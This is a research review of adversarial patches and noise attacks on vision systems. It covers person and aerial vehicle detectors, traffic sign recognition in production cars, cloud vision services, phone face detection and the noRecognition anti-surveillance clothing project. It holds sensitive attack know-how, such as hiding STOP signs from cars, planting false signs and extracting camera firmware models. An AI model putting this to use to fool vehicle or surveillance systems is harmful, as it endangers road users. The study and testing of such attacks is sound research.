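A camera's image signal processor turns raw sensor readings into a picture by reconstructing colours, removing noise and correcting the white balance, and this processing varies between makes. *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains a neural network to imitate such a processor, with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and noise removal. The method alternates between 20 steps that strengthen the patch and 20 that adjust the settings to weaken it.

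For each printed patch, two cameras and four phones each took 20 pictures of a person carrying it. A second person without a patch stood in the same scene. The table gives the share of pictures in which YOLOv5 missed the person with the patch.

| Patch | Lowest of six devices | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise (control) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| T-SEA | 0% | 5% | 0.8% |
| AdvPatch | 0% | 35% | 17.5% |
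| New method, no simulated camera | 55% | 85% | 70.0% |
| New method, random camera settings | 50% | 80% | 68.3% |
| New method, complete | 90% | 100% | 95.8% |

Simulating the camera helped only when the camera settings were unfavorable to the patch. The version with no simulated camera already beat AdvPatch by 52.5 points, so the simulation accounts for less than half of the new method's lead. T-SEA did badly partly because it tends to leave boxes around parts of the body, and Wei and colleagues counted a person as detected even if the box covered only half of them.

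With only twenty pictures per device, a result of 19 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 75% to almost 100%, and pictures from the same session are not fully independent. The printed patch did better than its digital version, which succeeded on 54.4% of people in the INRIA photographs. But the INRIA people were probably harder to hide than one volunteer in a controlled scene, so comparing the two rates doesn't measure the loss from printing.

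Wei and colleagues made their patch on YOLOv5 and attacked only YOLOv5, so they tested transfer between cameras but not between models. When they retrained YOLOv5 to resist the patch, the attack's success rate in photographs of the printed patch fell from 95.8% to zero. A patch that works on unfamiliar cameras can evidently still fail when the detector changes.

### Posters and clothing

Wu and colleagues tested printed patches on several detectors in 2019. They took 630 pictures of people holding posters at 15 locations, from two distances and with the poster at two heights. The controls included a white poster and the YOLOv2 patch held upside down. The upside-down patch did poorly, so the original worked because of its particular pattern and not just because it covered the body.

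Each photograph was tested on the detectors used to make the patch and on others, so the trial measured the combined effect of printing and changing detectors. Compared with Wu and colleagues' digital tests, the printed results suggest that the losses in effectiveness from these two changes are not independent. In the digital tests, the YOLOv2 patch was highly effective against the feature-pyramid version of Faster R-CNN. In the poster trial, that detector was the most robust, and the patches lowered its score only slightly. Printing may have weakened the patches more against this detector than against YOLOv2, although the people in the poster photographs may also have been easier for it to detect.

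FCOS was the detector most vulnerable to the posters, although Wu and colleagues never used it to train the patterns. Plain posters did not fool it, so the patterns did transfer. But FCOS was quite robust to the patterns when they were printed on clothing. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because shirts look more like the clothing in FCOS's training photographs than posters do.

The clothing trial used 360 photographs from ten locations, showing the front and back of each garment from two distances. Sweatshirts printed with a pattern trained against YOLOv2 hid the wearer from that detector about half the time, but the pattern transferred poorly to other detectors. Simulating fabric folds during training weakened the pattern, probably because it made the optimisation harder.

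To find out why printed patches lose strength, Wu and colleagues put printed patches on printouts of 20 COCO photographs and photographed them. These "paper dolls" did only slightly better than full-size posters. Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from the camera, through pixelation, compression and image processing. However, the dolls' patches were also printed, so the experiment does not completely separate the effect of the inks from that of the camera.

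Researchers have also physically tested newer methods designed for transfer. Yan and colleagues had volunteers wear printed TriPatch patterns and report that the detector failed to find the volunteers. They also tested 24-centimetre prints under several viewing conditions and report high success rates. The example pictures from Zhu and colleagues' printed AdvAD trials show that a printed patch can work, but not how often it works on a held-out detector.

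### Vehicles seen from the air

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares two main ways to hide a car from an overhead camera: a patch about 1.2 metres wide on the roof, and a set of long strips on the ground around the car. The last column gives results for two parked cars in sunlight, filmed from about 40 metres up.

| Placement | mAP on screen | mAP, random pattern | Objectness lost on screen | Objectness lost, random pattern | Objectness lost in print |
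|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 5.98 | 20.01 | 72.6% | 29.1% | 74.9% and 71.5% |
| Around the car | 7.46 | 27.28 | 85.5% | 20.7% | 57.1% and 25.2% |

Measured by loss of objectness, the strips worked better on screen and the roof patch worked better in print. Woo and Lee suggest that this is because the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it. Measured by mAP, the roof patch was already slightly better on screen, so the reversal depends on the measure. Their finding that simulating weather during training does not help also depends on the measure, since it made the patches less effective in every placement by objectness but more effective by mAP.

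In these two cases, the roof patch was almost as effective in print as on screen, unlike Biton and colleagues' patches. In a car park filmed from about 60 metres, it reduced objectness by 25% to 79%. The 25% reduction is no better than the random roof pattern achieved on screen, and the study had no printed control.

The trial used 7,351 frames showing only three cars, which is less than five minutes of video at 25 frames per second. The caption of the physical results table also cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so some of the measurements may be older than the study. The only detector in the trial was YOLOv3, which Woo and Lee also used to make the patches, so they did not test transfer between detectors.

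In an earlier trial, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) judged printed patches entirely ineffective. They filmed 22 videos of a Jeep in the Californian desert from a drone, mostly at about 120 metres. They made patches on four versions of Faster R-CNN and ran all four on every image with a printed patch, so they too measured the effects of printing and changing models together. Because the patches failed even on the models they were made for, the trial could not show how well they transfer. The drone footage differed from the images used to make the patches, which probably made the attack harder.

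Shrestha and colleagues tested transfer in simulation, using 2,534 aerial views of three vehicles. They made some patches from an idealised set of colours and others from colours their printer could reproduce. They used the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 and the detector RetinaNet as surrogates. As a control, they tested an unoptimised cargo marking of the same size on each victim. The table gives the share of vehicles that a model found without the patch but missed with it, averaged over three training runs per patch.

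| Model | Control | Idealised colours | Printable colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B0 (surrogate) | 0.1% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| SegFormer-B2 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 17.3% | 65.5% | 77.5% |
| FCN-R50 | 1.2% | 18.7% | 21.3% |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 1.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 0.3% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| CLIPSeg, prompt "a car" | 32.6% | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| CLIPSeg, prompt "a parked car" | 37.0% | 53.6% | 41.4% |
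| RetinaNet (surrogate) | 3.4% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| FCOS | 4.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| YOLOv8n | 3.7% | 6.2% | 4.4% |

Transfer to segmentation models varied widely. The patches degraded DeepLabv3 much more than they degraded their own surrogate, although DeepLabv3 found only 27% of the vehicles even without them. They had almost no effect on SegFormer-B2, a larger model from the surrogate's own family. They also worked on CLIPSeg, which finds whatever object the user names, but the plain marking alone hid about a third of the vehicles from it. On detectors, the pattern added less than 3 points to the control's effect, even on RetinaNet.

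Restricting the inks made the patch stronger on some models and weaker on others. The choice of colours mattered more than their number or saturation. On SegFormer-B0, three random palettes with the same number of colours, the same lightness and similar saturation gave success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%.

Requiring the patch to be universal also lowered its success rate. In a separate test on 24 views, a printable universal patch hid the vehicle from SegFormer-B0 in 41.7% of cases, while printable patches fitted to each view succeeded every time. A successful demonstration with a patch made for one scene is therefore poor evidence of how well universal patches work.

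Shrestha and colleagues then printed the patch with the measured colours, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without it. The patch never hid the vehicle from RetinaNet, one of the surrogates, in the 21 pairs that matched the simulated range of heights. With 21 pairs, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%. Even if the printed patch had kept its overall simulated success rate of 5.1%, it would have failed on all 21 pairs about a third of the time. They could not test printed transfer to segmentation models, because SegFormer-B0 located the unpatched vehicle accurately enough in only 5 of 24 photographs. They estimate that detecting a true success rate of 12%, which they give as the simulated rate from nearly overhead, would take on the order of 100 usable pairs.

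## Road tests on commercial cars

In the trials with printed patches, researchers chose the models they attacked and could run them on any photograph. Outsiders have much less access to the models in a production car. Most tests on real cars therefore target traffic sign recognition, the driver-assistance function that reads road signs with a front camera. The dashboard shows what the function has read, so a passenger can tell whether an attack has worked without access to the software.

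### Three attacks on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran the broadest of these tests. They took three published attacks that hide road signs from detectors:

- RP2, from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, covers a STOP sign with a printed poster or puts stickers on it. Outdoors, the poster hid the sign from YOLOv2 72.5% of the time and the stickers 63.5%.
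- SIB, from Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, uses stickers that cover 20% to 25% of a STOP sign. The training also disturbs the detector's internal features, not just its final output.
- FTE, from Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, alters the face of the sign itself. The training blurs the images and lowers their resolution to imitate a car's camera.

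Each pattern is made for one kind of sign but has to work from many distances and angles and against many backgrounds, so it is universal in that narrower sense.

Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks on two surrogate models and tried them on four car models from 2023 and 2024, which they call C1 to C4. They drove each car past the altered signs at 5 mph in sunlight, three times for every combination of attack, surrogate, car and type of sign. Two of the 30 combinations worked, both on the STOP sign function of C2, and each worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models in the original papers.

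### The published average

The 51.6% figure combines very different results. Zhao and colleagues report that RP2's stickers transferred from YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN 18.9% of the time. FTE's hiding attack, made on YOLOv5, averaged 89.8% on four other detectors. If the 51.6% is a plain mean of the three papers' rates, SIB's rate is about 46%.

SIB's own results depended heavily on the surrogate model. Stickers made on Faster R-CNN hid the sign from four other detectors in 58% to 78% of outdoor video frames. Stickers made on YOLOv3 hid it in only 21% to 72% of indoor frames, even though the attack was generally stronger indoors.

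The high FTE figure also comes from favourable conditions. Jia and colleagues trained the surrogate and all four victims on the same collection of Chinese traffic signs, TT100K, whereas the manufacturers of C1 to C4 presumably trained their systems on their own footage.

The two averages also count different things. SIB and FTE are scored by the share of video frames in which the detector misses the sign, while a test on a car is scored by whether the sign appears on the dashboard at any point during the approach. An attack that transfers well by the first measure could still do badly by the second.

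### Spatial memorisation

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars have a design they call spatial memorisation. Once the system has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it, even if the detector stops detecting it. This makes hiding a sign much harder, because the patch has to work throughout the approach, but it makes getting the system to register a false sign easier, because one recognition is enough.

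The researchers propose two system-level metrics to take account of this, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks, which create a false sign. Suppose the approach consists of $n$ moments, and the attack succeeds at moment $i$ with probability $p_i$. If the moments are independent, the two metrics come down to

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i)$$

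If detections at ten moments are independent, a patch that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment hides it for the whole approach with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. A false sign that the car detects only 10% of the time at each moment appears on the dashboard at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$.

This can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Jia and colleagues report per-frame success rates on each of the four held-out detectors. The table shows the results of applying the formulas to those rates, again with ten independent moments.

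| Detector | Hiding, per frame | Hiding, whole approach | False sign, per frame | False sign, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 95.0% | 60% | 54.7% | over 99% |
| SSD | 95.4% | 62% | 28.2% | 96% |
| RetinaNet | 71.0% | 3% | 11.9% | 72% |
| CenterNet | 97.6% | 79% | 19.7% | 89% |

Counted by frame, hiding is the stronger attack on every detector. Counted by approach, the false sign is.

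A patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, when the car has moved only a few centimetres, so real moments are not independent. If the patch worked either at every moment of an approach or at none, the 90% patch would hide the sign on 90% of approaches. The true figure lies between 35% and 90%, and the 35% depends on a guess at the number of moments.

Failures also cluster at certain distances. On a car with memorisation, the result depends on the distance at which the attack is weakest. Averaged over four viewing angles, SIB's stickers hid a STOP sign in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but 70% at 10 to 15 metres, because nearby signs are easier to recognise. Such a car would probably recognise the sign late in its approach, which is a failed attack under SysHA. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that a car that first detects a STOP sign at 10 metres may be unable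 to stop in time.

The low test speed probably also made the attacks harder. A car takes about 11 seconds to cover 25 metres at 5 mph, compared with 1.4 seconds at 40 mph. The slow car's camera therefore gets eight times as many chances to recognise the sign, although neighbouring frames are also more alike.

### Whether memorisation explains the low success rate

In theory, memorisation could account for most of the gap. If each of the three attacks had to succeed at all of ten independent moments, with its average transfer rate as the chance of success each time, their mean success rate would fall from 51.6% to about 11%, and nearly all of the remaining success would come from FTE. With about fifteen moments, the mean would fall to the 6.67% that Wang and colleagues measured.

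Memorisation alone cannot explain the results for individual cars. C1, the car without memorisation, should have been the easiest to fool, because a patch only had to hide the sign from it at the moment that mattered, yet no attack fooled it. Attacks fooled only C2, which has memorisation. Memorisation may well have defeated some patches on C2, C3 and C4, but something else must have protected C1 and may have protected the other cars too.

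The successes on C2 are more impressive than the overall rate suggests. If each approach is treated as ten independent moments, a patch would have to work about 98% of the time at each moment to have even odds of hiding a sign throughout three approaches. Whatever model C2 uses for STOP signs seems to have a good deal in common with one or both surrogates.

Private training data are a plausible reason for the failures on C1, given the noise experiments described earlier. Private data do not give complete protection, however, because C2's maker presumably used them too.

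The type of sign may matter as well. RP2 and SIB were designed to hide STOP signs, which have a shape and colour that no other sign shares. Speed limit signs differ from one another only in their digits, and a manufacturer may use a separate model or separate rules for them. Both successes involved STOP signs, so they are weak evidence of how well the same methods would hide a speed limit sign.

A third possibility is that the rebuilt attacks were weaker than the originals. Some of the code was never released, so Wang and colleagues had to reconstruct it from the published descriptions. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) left FTE out of the comparison of success rates in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, a later study with two of the same researchers. They explain that Jia and colleagues' paper lacks details needed for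 a fair reproduction, such as the range of image transformations and the training settings.

However, SIB also transferred poorly when Ma and colleagues tested a false STOP sign obtained from the original team. They pasted it into 1,000 street and other background scenes. YOLOv3, the surrogate, detected a STOP sign in 98.6% of them, but seven other detectors did so in only 5.4% on average. Ma and colleagues tested the appearing version of the attack, while Wang and colleagues tested the hiding version, but the result suggests that the original transfer rates depended on Zhao and colleagues' filming conditions.

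Researchers could separate memorisation from poor transfer by clearing a car's memory, briefly uncovering the altered sign at a fixed distance, and checking whether the car displays the sign. If a patch usually hid the sign in these single exposures but failed over a full approach, memorisation would be the cause. If the car recognised the sign on the first exposure, the patch would not have transferred.

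### Three runs and four cars

Three runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, and three failures are compatible with a rate as high as 71%. A patch that fooled a car on half of all approaches would still fail in all three runs one time in eight.

The outcomes seem to be nearly all or nothing, since both successful combinations worked every time. The 90 runs therefore amount to about 30 separate observations, and repeating the same combinations more often would have added less information than independent runs. Two successes out of 30 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 22%. Even that range is too narrow, because the same few patterns were tried on every car, and a new print or training run might have given a different result.

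The attacks fooled one of the four car models tested, which is a small sample for a claim about cars in general. If the four were a random draw from all models on the road, the share that at least one of these attacks could fool would be anywhere between 1% and 81%. The result rules out the idea that these attacks work on commercial cars about as often as on research models, but it cannot show how rare vulnerable commercial models are.

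### Earlier tests on single cars

A trial that Wang and colleagues leave out of their table of earlier work had much more success. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) at Harman, a supplier of car electronics, altered speed limit signs to try to make a car read a different limit. They made the changes in shades of grey so that they looked like wear or sun damage. The changes could cover the whole face of the sign, which makes them closer to FTE than to a sticker.

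Printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive, and they expected fewer than 5% to fool the car. They therefore selected the signs in several steps:

1. Make about 1,500 altered signs using classifiers trained on German traffic signs.
2. Show each one on a television and photograph it from different angles and distances.
3. Run a second classifier, which played no part in making the signs, on the photographs.
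4. Keep the signs that the second classifier misread in more than 90% of the views in which it read the unaltered sign correctly. About 100 remained.
5. Choose a final set by hand and print it at full size.

The researchers then drove a production car past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert, and read the output of its sign recognition system from the car's internal network. About 40% of the signs fooled the system, and those signs did so on almost every lap. That consistency matches the all-or-nothing pattern in Wang and colleagues' results.

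The 40% is the rate for the best of 1,500 candidates, not a typical transfer rate. It may be the more relevant number for an attacker, who needs only one working sign and could select it without access to the car. The scoring was partly stricter than that of a hiding attack, because Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign as a failure if the car didn't react to it. They counted it as a success if the system froze for about a minute, as unexpectedly happened with some signs.

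Speed may also have helped, because at 50 km/h each sign was in the camera's view for about a sixth as long as at 5 mph. But the car, the type of attack and the selection also differed from those in the later study, so comparing the two success rates cannot isolate the effect of any one factor.

Jia and colleagues tested FTE on one car, an unnamed 2021 model that could read only speed limits. The car displayed 40 after passing an ordinary 40 km/h sign, but not after passing a sign altered to be invisible to detectors or one altered to be misread. The researchers do not say how many times they drove past each sign, so the test shows that FTE can work on a commercial system, but not how often it does.

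In 2024, another team tested false STOP signs on a Tesla Model 3. They used text-to-image models, with no further optimisation, to generate pictures of STOP signs that lacked some of the usual features, such as the red colour or the correct shape. They picked the 11 pictures that research detectors, mainly YOLOv5, recognised most confidently, and held printouts in front of the car's cameras. The Tesla displayed a STOP sign for eight of them. With so few pictures, the true rate could be anywhere from 39% to 94%. The pictures became less reliable when the distance changed, so the team doubted that they posed an immediate threat to a fast-moving car.

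### False signs on two newer cars

Ma and colleagues built on that method. Their attack, DiffSign, also uses a text-to-image model, but steers it towards pictures that a surrogate detector, YOLOv5, recognises as a chosen sign. A second term in the loss uses CLIP to keep out features that would give the poster away to people, such as the word "STOP". Without the steering from YOLOv5, DiffSign's success rate in digital tests fell below 1%.

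The road tests used two production cars from leading brands, which drove past 60-centimetre posters on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each scenario. The poster was meant to make one car display a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "Children Crossing" sign. The posters stood straight ahead or to the side. After every run, the car was moved away and its memory was confirmed clear, so that one success could not carry over to the next run. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs.

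This fits the account of memorisation, since a false sign has to work only once. DiffSign also transferred well in digital tests, where its false STOP sign succeeded on average 83% of the time on seven detectors other than the surrogate, compared with 5.4% for SIB's. It did better on Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN than on YOLOv5, so it does not seem to overfit to its surrogate. Whatever data the two manufacturers used did not prevent the attack.

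The posters may have succeeded partly because they look like signs. When Ma and colleagues left only the text out of the description given to the image model, the pictures fooled detectors 82% of the time. When they left out the shape, the rate was 62%, and when they left out shape, colour, text and pattern together, it was 54%. In their survey, 21% of people thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. Any traffic sign detector has to respond to shape and colour, whatever it was trained on, so an attack that keeps some of these features should transfer more easily than an abstract pattern. The team did not report a road test of a poster with a plain shape in the right colours, which would have been a useful control.

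The 97% does not contradict the 6.67%, because the two figures come from tests with different aims, different methods and, as far as anyone can tell, different cars. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that two cars and two kinds of sign are a small sample.

A car that shows a false sign on its dashboard does not necessarily stop for it. In the CARLA simulator, DiffSign's false STOP sign made a simulated car stop in all ten runs. The SIB poster never did, because the detector recognised it only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision. SysAA would count that late recognition as a success, so it can overstate the danger of a false sign, just as SysHA can understate the danger of hiding a real one until the last moment. Other recent work on vehicle behaviour, such as *Beyond Crash* (2026) and *Dynamic Deception* (2026), tests transfer on research driving models or in simulation,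 not on production cars.

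## Cloud vision services and surveillance cameras

Cloud vision services are easier to test than production cars, which show an outsider little more than a symbol on the dashboard. Anyone with an account can upload an image and read the labels and confidence scores that the service returns. The attacker also controls every pixel of the upload, so no printer or lens weakens the attack. Surveillance cameras fall between the two. Their models are closed and a patch reaches them only through a lens, but some cameras run the model on the device itself, where an attacker may be able to access it.

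### Noise attacks on four cloud services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran a large test of transfer to Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. They used noise perturbations, not patches. The tasks were recognising objects and classifying faces as male or female, though Google's service does not do the second. They altered 200 photographs under each of 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack algorithm, which produced 36,000 test images.

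Scoring the answers was harder than in laboratory tests, because each service returns several labels from its own vocabulary. AWS, for example, labelled a picture of a baseball "sports" with 91.7% confidence, "sphere" with 86.7% and "baseball" with 78.9%. Mao and colleagues therefore decided by hand which of each service's labels matched their ten object classes. They ignored labels below 50% confidence for Google and AWS, and below 10% for Alibaba and Baidu because those two tend to give lower scores.

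The table shows average success rates for surrogates from the ResNet family. "True label lost" means no remaining label matched the object. "Surrogate's label gained", the targeted measure, means the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate.

| Service | True label lost | Surrogate's label gained | Women classified as men | Men classified as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | – | – |
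| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

These are the rates for an attacker who picks a method at random, and most of them are low. They may include some photographs that the service would have mislabelled without any noise, since the researchers chose the original photographs at random. On Alibaba, the wrong label appeared more often than the right one disappeared, so the noise often added a wrong label without removing the right one. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the companies by these figures, which depend on the ten classes and the matching done by hand.

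Their surrogates were also weak by the standards of a serious attacker. For the object task, they trained or fine-tuned each one on at most about 500 photographs per class. Each attack in either task used only one surrogate.

### Where the laboratory findings failed

Mao and colleagues compared their results with six conclusions from earlier laboratory work.

| Laboratory finding | On the cloud services |
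|---|---|
| Untargeted attacks transfer easily, and targeted ones almost never do | Both succeeded at modest rates |
| Noise made in one step transfers better than noise refined over many steps | Confirmed |
| Simpler surrogates are better | More layers neither helped nor hurt consistently |
| VGG networks are the best surrogates | No architecture was best |
| Allowing a larger change to each pixel greatly improves transfer | The total size of the change mattered much more |
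| A larger gap between the surrogate's raw scores improves transfer | It often made no difference, and the gap in probabilities was a better guide |

The third result seems to contradict Demontis and colleagues, but the two teams measured simplicity differently. Demontis and colleagues used the variability of the surrogate's loss. Mao and colleagues counted layers and parameters instead, because calculating that variability on large networks would have taken too much computation. In the object task, a 50-layer ResNet did about as well as an 18-layer one, and in the gender task it did about 2 points worse. The cloud test therefore shows that depth is a poor guide to choosing a surrogate, but it does not refute the theory.

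The surrogate's training and depth made little difference. In a regression of the rate at which services lost the true label, the choice of service alone accounted for about 65% of the variation. Adding the surrogate's pretraining and training images raised this to 66%, and adding the attack algorithm raised it to 90%. Adding depth left it unchanged. The success of Cao and colleagues' patches also depended more on the victim than on the surrogate.

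One of the nine algorithms produced universal noise, a single pattern added to every photograph. It made the services lose the true label about as often as PGD, which computes new noise for each image; the two differed by only 0.3 points. FGSM, a one-step method that also computes noise for each image, did 7.3 points better than the universal noise. Making an attack universal therefore need not weaken it much against commercial services, although Mao and colleagues did not match the size of the noise across all nine algorithms.

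### Higher success on Google Cloud Vision

An attacker with more surrogates and a few queries can do far better than those averages. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, fooled Google Cloud Vision on 91% of images with an average of 2.9 queries per image. Their attack was untargeted and again added noise over the whole image.

BASES combines transfer with a query-based search. It makes noise against an ensemble of about 20 public surrogate classifiers, starting with equal weights, and sends the altered image to the victim model. If the attack fails, BASES tries a higher and a lower weight for one surrogate, makes new noise with each, and keeps whichever works better against the victim. The search therefore covers about 20 weights instead of the many thousands of pixel values in an image.

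The first query is a pure transfer attack, and each change of weight takes at most two more. The attack averaged only 2.9 queries, so most of its success must have come from the surrogates. The 91% is still not strictly a transfer rate, because the attack used the service's answers in choosing the final noise. It is also hard to compare with the 23.2% that Mao and colleagues measured on Google, since the two teams used different images and different rules for success.

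The success of targeted attacks depends heavily on the surrogate model. In *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a standard attack made on ResNet-50 produced the chosen label on four other public classifiers 38.6% of the time on average, but the same attack made on Inception-v3 did so only 2.1% of the time. Zeng and colleagues' own method raised these rates to 49.7% and 8.4%. They report that it also outperformed existing attacks on Google Cloud Vision.

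Their explanation for failed targeted attacks is also relevant to patches. Different models rely on different parts of an image to recognize the same object. When Zeng and colleagues generated ordinary adversarial noise on VGG16, the area VGG16 used for the target label covered only 38% of the area ResNet-50 used. Their method places the target in many parts of the image at once, which raised the overlap to 65%.

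### From noise to patches

A patch occupies one place, so it cannot copy that strategy. This may not matter, because a strong patch can dominate a network's features and draw the victim model's attention wherever the patch is placed. Yu and colleagues showed this effect on models the attacker can inspect, but a closed service may not respond to the same pattern.

Mao and colleagues' finding about the total size of the change gives another way to compare the two kinds of attack. They measured the total by the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If noise changes every value by 16 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a patch covering a fraction $a$ of the image has the same norm when it changes its own pixels by

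$$c = \frac{16}{\sqrt{a}}$$

For a patch covering 5% of the image, $c$ is about 72 levels, which an ordinary printed pattern can easily reach. For one covering 1%, it is 160. By this measure, a patch of moderate size is at least as strong as strong noise. But the correlation comes from noise attacks, and it may not hold when the change is confined to one corner of the image.

The evidence from patches on closed services is less favourable to the attacker. Brown and colleagues' printed toaster patch affected a commercial recognition app only when it filled a large part of the picture. A strong noise attack on GPT-4o also lost most of its success when Guo and colleagues confined it to 1% of the image. They kept the limit of 16 levels, so the total change shrank about tenfold, which may explain part of the loss. The high success rates on Google Cloud Vision therefore cannot be used to estimate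 how well a printed universal patch would work, although they do show that closed services share weaknesses with public models.

### Face detection on phones and cameras

In *Got My "Invisibility" Patch*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made patches for people to wear on their cheeks, using only public face detectors as surrogates. They tested the patches on an iPhone, three Android phones, a laptop and a surveillance camera that also measures body temperature. The software included the phones' built-in camera apps, BeautyCam and the payment app Alipay. The researchers had no details of any of these systems.

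Their method computes heat maps of the image regions that several public surrogate detectors rely on, merges them, and optimises the patch to move this attention away from the face, rather than to lower the detection scores directly. The reasoning is that detectors with different outputs may still rely on the same parts of a face. This is close to the idea behind Zeng and colleagues' attack, but with a face detector the attacker has the advantage of knowing where to put the patch, because the important region is always the face.

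Ma and colleagues report that the patches disabled face detection on these products for a varied group of 17 people, and that hats and glasses made no difference. The patches also lowered the confidence of several recent public detectors that were not used to make them. Ma and colleagues attribute the low success rate of an earlier physical attack on closed face detectors to poor transfer from the public model to the product.

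Testing six devices gives better evidence of transfer to products than testing one, because the six probably do not all run the same detector. The results are weaker evidence about surveillance in general. Five of the six devices were phones or laptops, which people normally use at close range, where a patch on the cheek fills many pixels. A camera mounted high on a wall would record the same patch in much less detail. Covering both cheeks may also hinder a detector whatever the pattern, so a plain patch of the same size and shape would be the natural control.

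A patch that hides a face from the detector could prevent the system from identifying somebody, because face recognition normally needs a detected face. A camera system that detects whole bodies could still record and follow that person.

### Taking the model out of the camera

Cloud companies keep their models on their own servers, but a camera that analyses video itself has to store the model on a device its owner can physically access. Somebody who extracts that model can run a white-box attack without needing a surrogate model or a search by queries.

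The noRecognition project, run by Kansas City cybersecurity professional Bill Swearingen, makes patterns meant to keep surveillance software from recognising people and vehicles. One of its test models is a version of the detector YOLOv5 that came from the firmware of commercial surveillance cameras, according to *DarkCogswell* (2026), a summary of the project's research page on the amateur-radio blog hamradio.my. In digital trials, patterns covering a whole garment kept this model from detecting the wearer in 148 of 240 cases (61.7%).

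If the trials were independent, the true rate would be between about 55% and 68%. They probably were not, because the same people appear from several angles. The project tests its patterns on people who did not appear in training, so the result should carry over to other wearers. The project does not measure transfer to another model, because the camera's own detector was available.

The project compares its patterns with a solid black garment of the same size, which is a suitable control. But hamradio.my gives no failure rate for the black garment in this test, and the 61.7% appears to be the total before subtracting that rate. If black clothing alone had hidden the wearer in 20% of cases, the pattern would have added about 42 percentage points.

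The same summary reports 90% success on a public YOLOv5 model. If the patterns were equally well optimised for both models, the version in real cameras was clearly harder to fool, even though both have the same basic design. In that case, tests on public weights would overstate the danger to a product built on them.

Even after extracting the model, the attacker needs a pattern that survives printing, folds in the cloth and the camera's lens, none of which affected the digital trials. The manufacturer can also replace the model with a software update. The attacker would then have to rely on transfer again, although the old model would probably be a better surrogate than a public one, because the old and new models may share much of their training data.

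### What noRecognition claims

In June 2026, Startland News' *No Recognition* described a project that tested clothing patterns on ten models and still aimed to check printed fabric with physical cameras. By August the project had 11 models, and Swearingen told reporters that he had run about 31 million tests. Fast Company Middle East gives the figure as 31.7 million and specifies that the tests were digital.

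*Project noRecognition* (Paganini, 2026) refers to 31 million patterns, but that figure is the number of tests. Each test is one trial of a pattern, and each pattern needs many trials. If every pattern went through 240 trials on each of 11 models, 31 million tests would cover fewer than 12,000 patterns. The total measures how long the search was, not how well the resulting patterns work. A long search also makes it more likely that luck raised the best pattern's score, so its success rate needs checking in fresh trials.

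According to TechSpot, Swearingen also says that the system has produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source algorithms. This could mean that one pattern defeats every model or that each model has some pattern that defeats it. Only the first would be good evidence of a universal pattern that transfers. If the 61.7% is typical of the harder models, "defeat" evidently does not mean success every time.

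According to TechSpot, the 11 algorithms include software used in systems associated with Flock's licence plate readers, Axon's body cameras and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. But these companies may have retrained the software on their own images, so a pattern that defeats the public version may fail against their products.

Swearingen is keeping the strongest patterns private so that camera companies cannot quickly build defences against them. This is a reasonable precaution for the project, but it prevents other researchers from checking its main claim. The project also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it is raising money by selling printed T-shirts and hoodies.

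### One car and one Flock camera

The project's first public test took place in August 2026 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen and the YouTube channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of the patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock Safety. Flock's cameras read licence plates, and the company says they can also identify a vehicle by its make, colour and visible details such as roof racks.

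Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) reports that the camera recorded the car but apparently did not classify it as a car. Bitdefender likewise reports that the detection software logged nothing, and that Swearingen found the wheels a challenge. Swearingen told TechCrunch that the test had proved the pattern effective.

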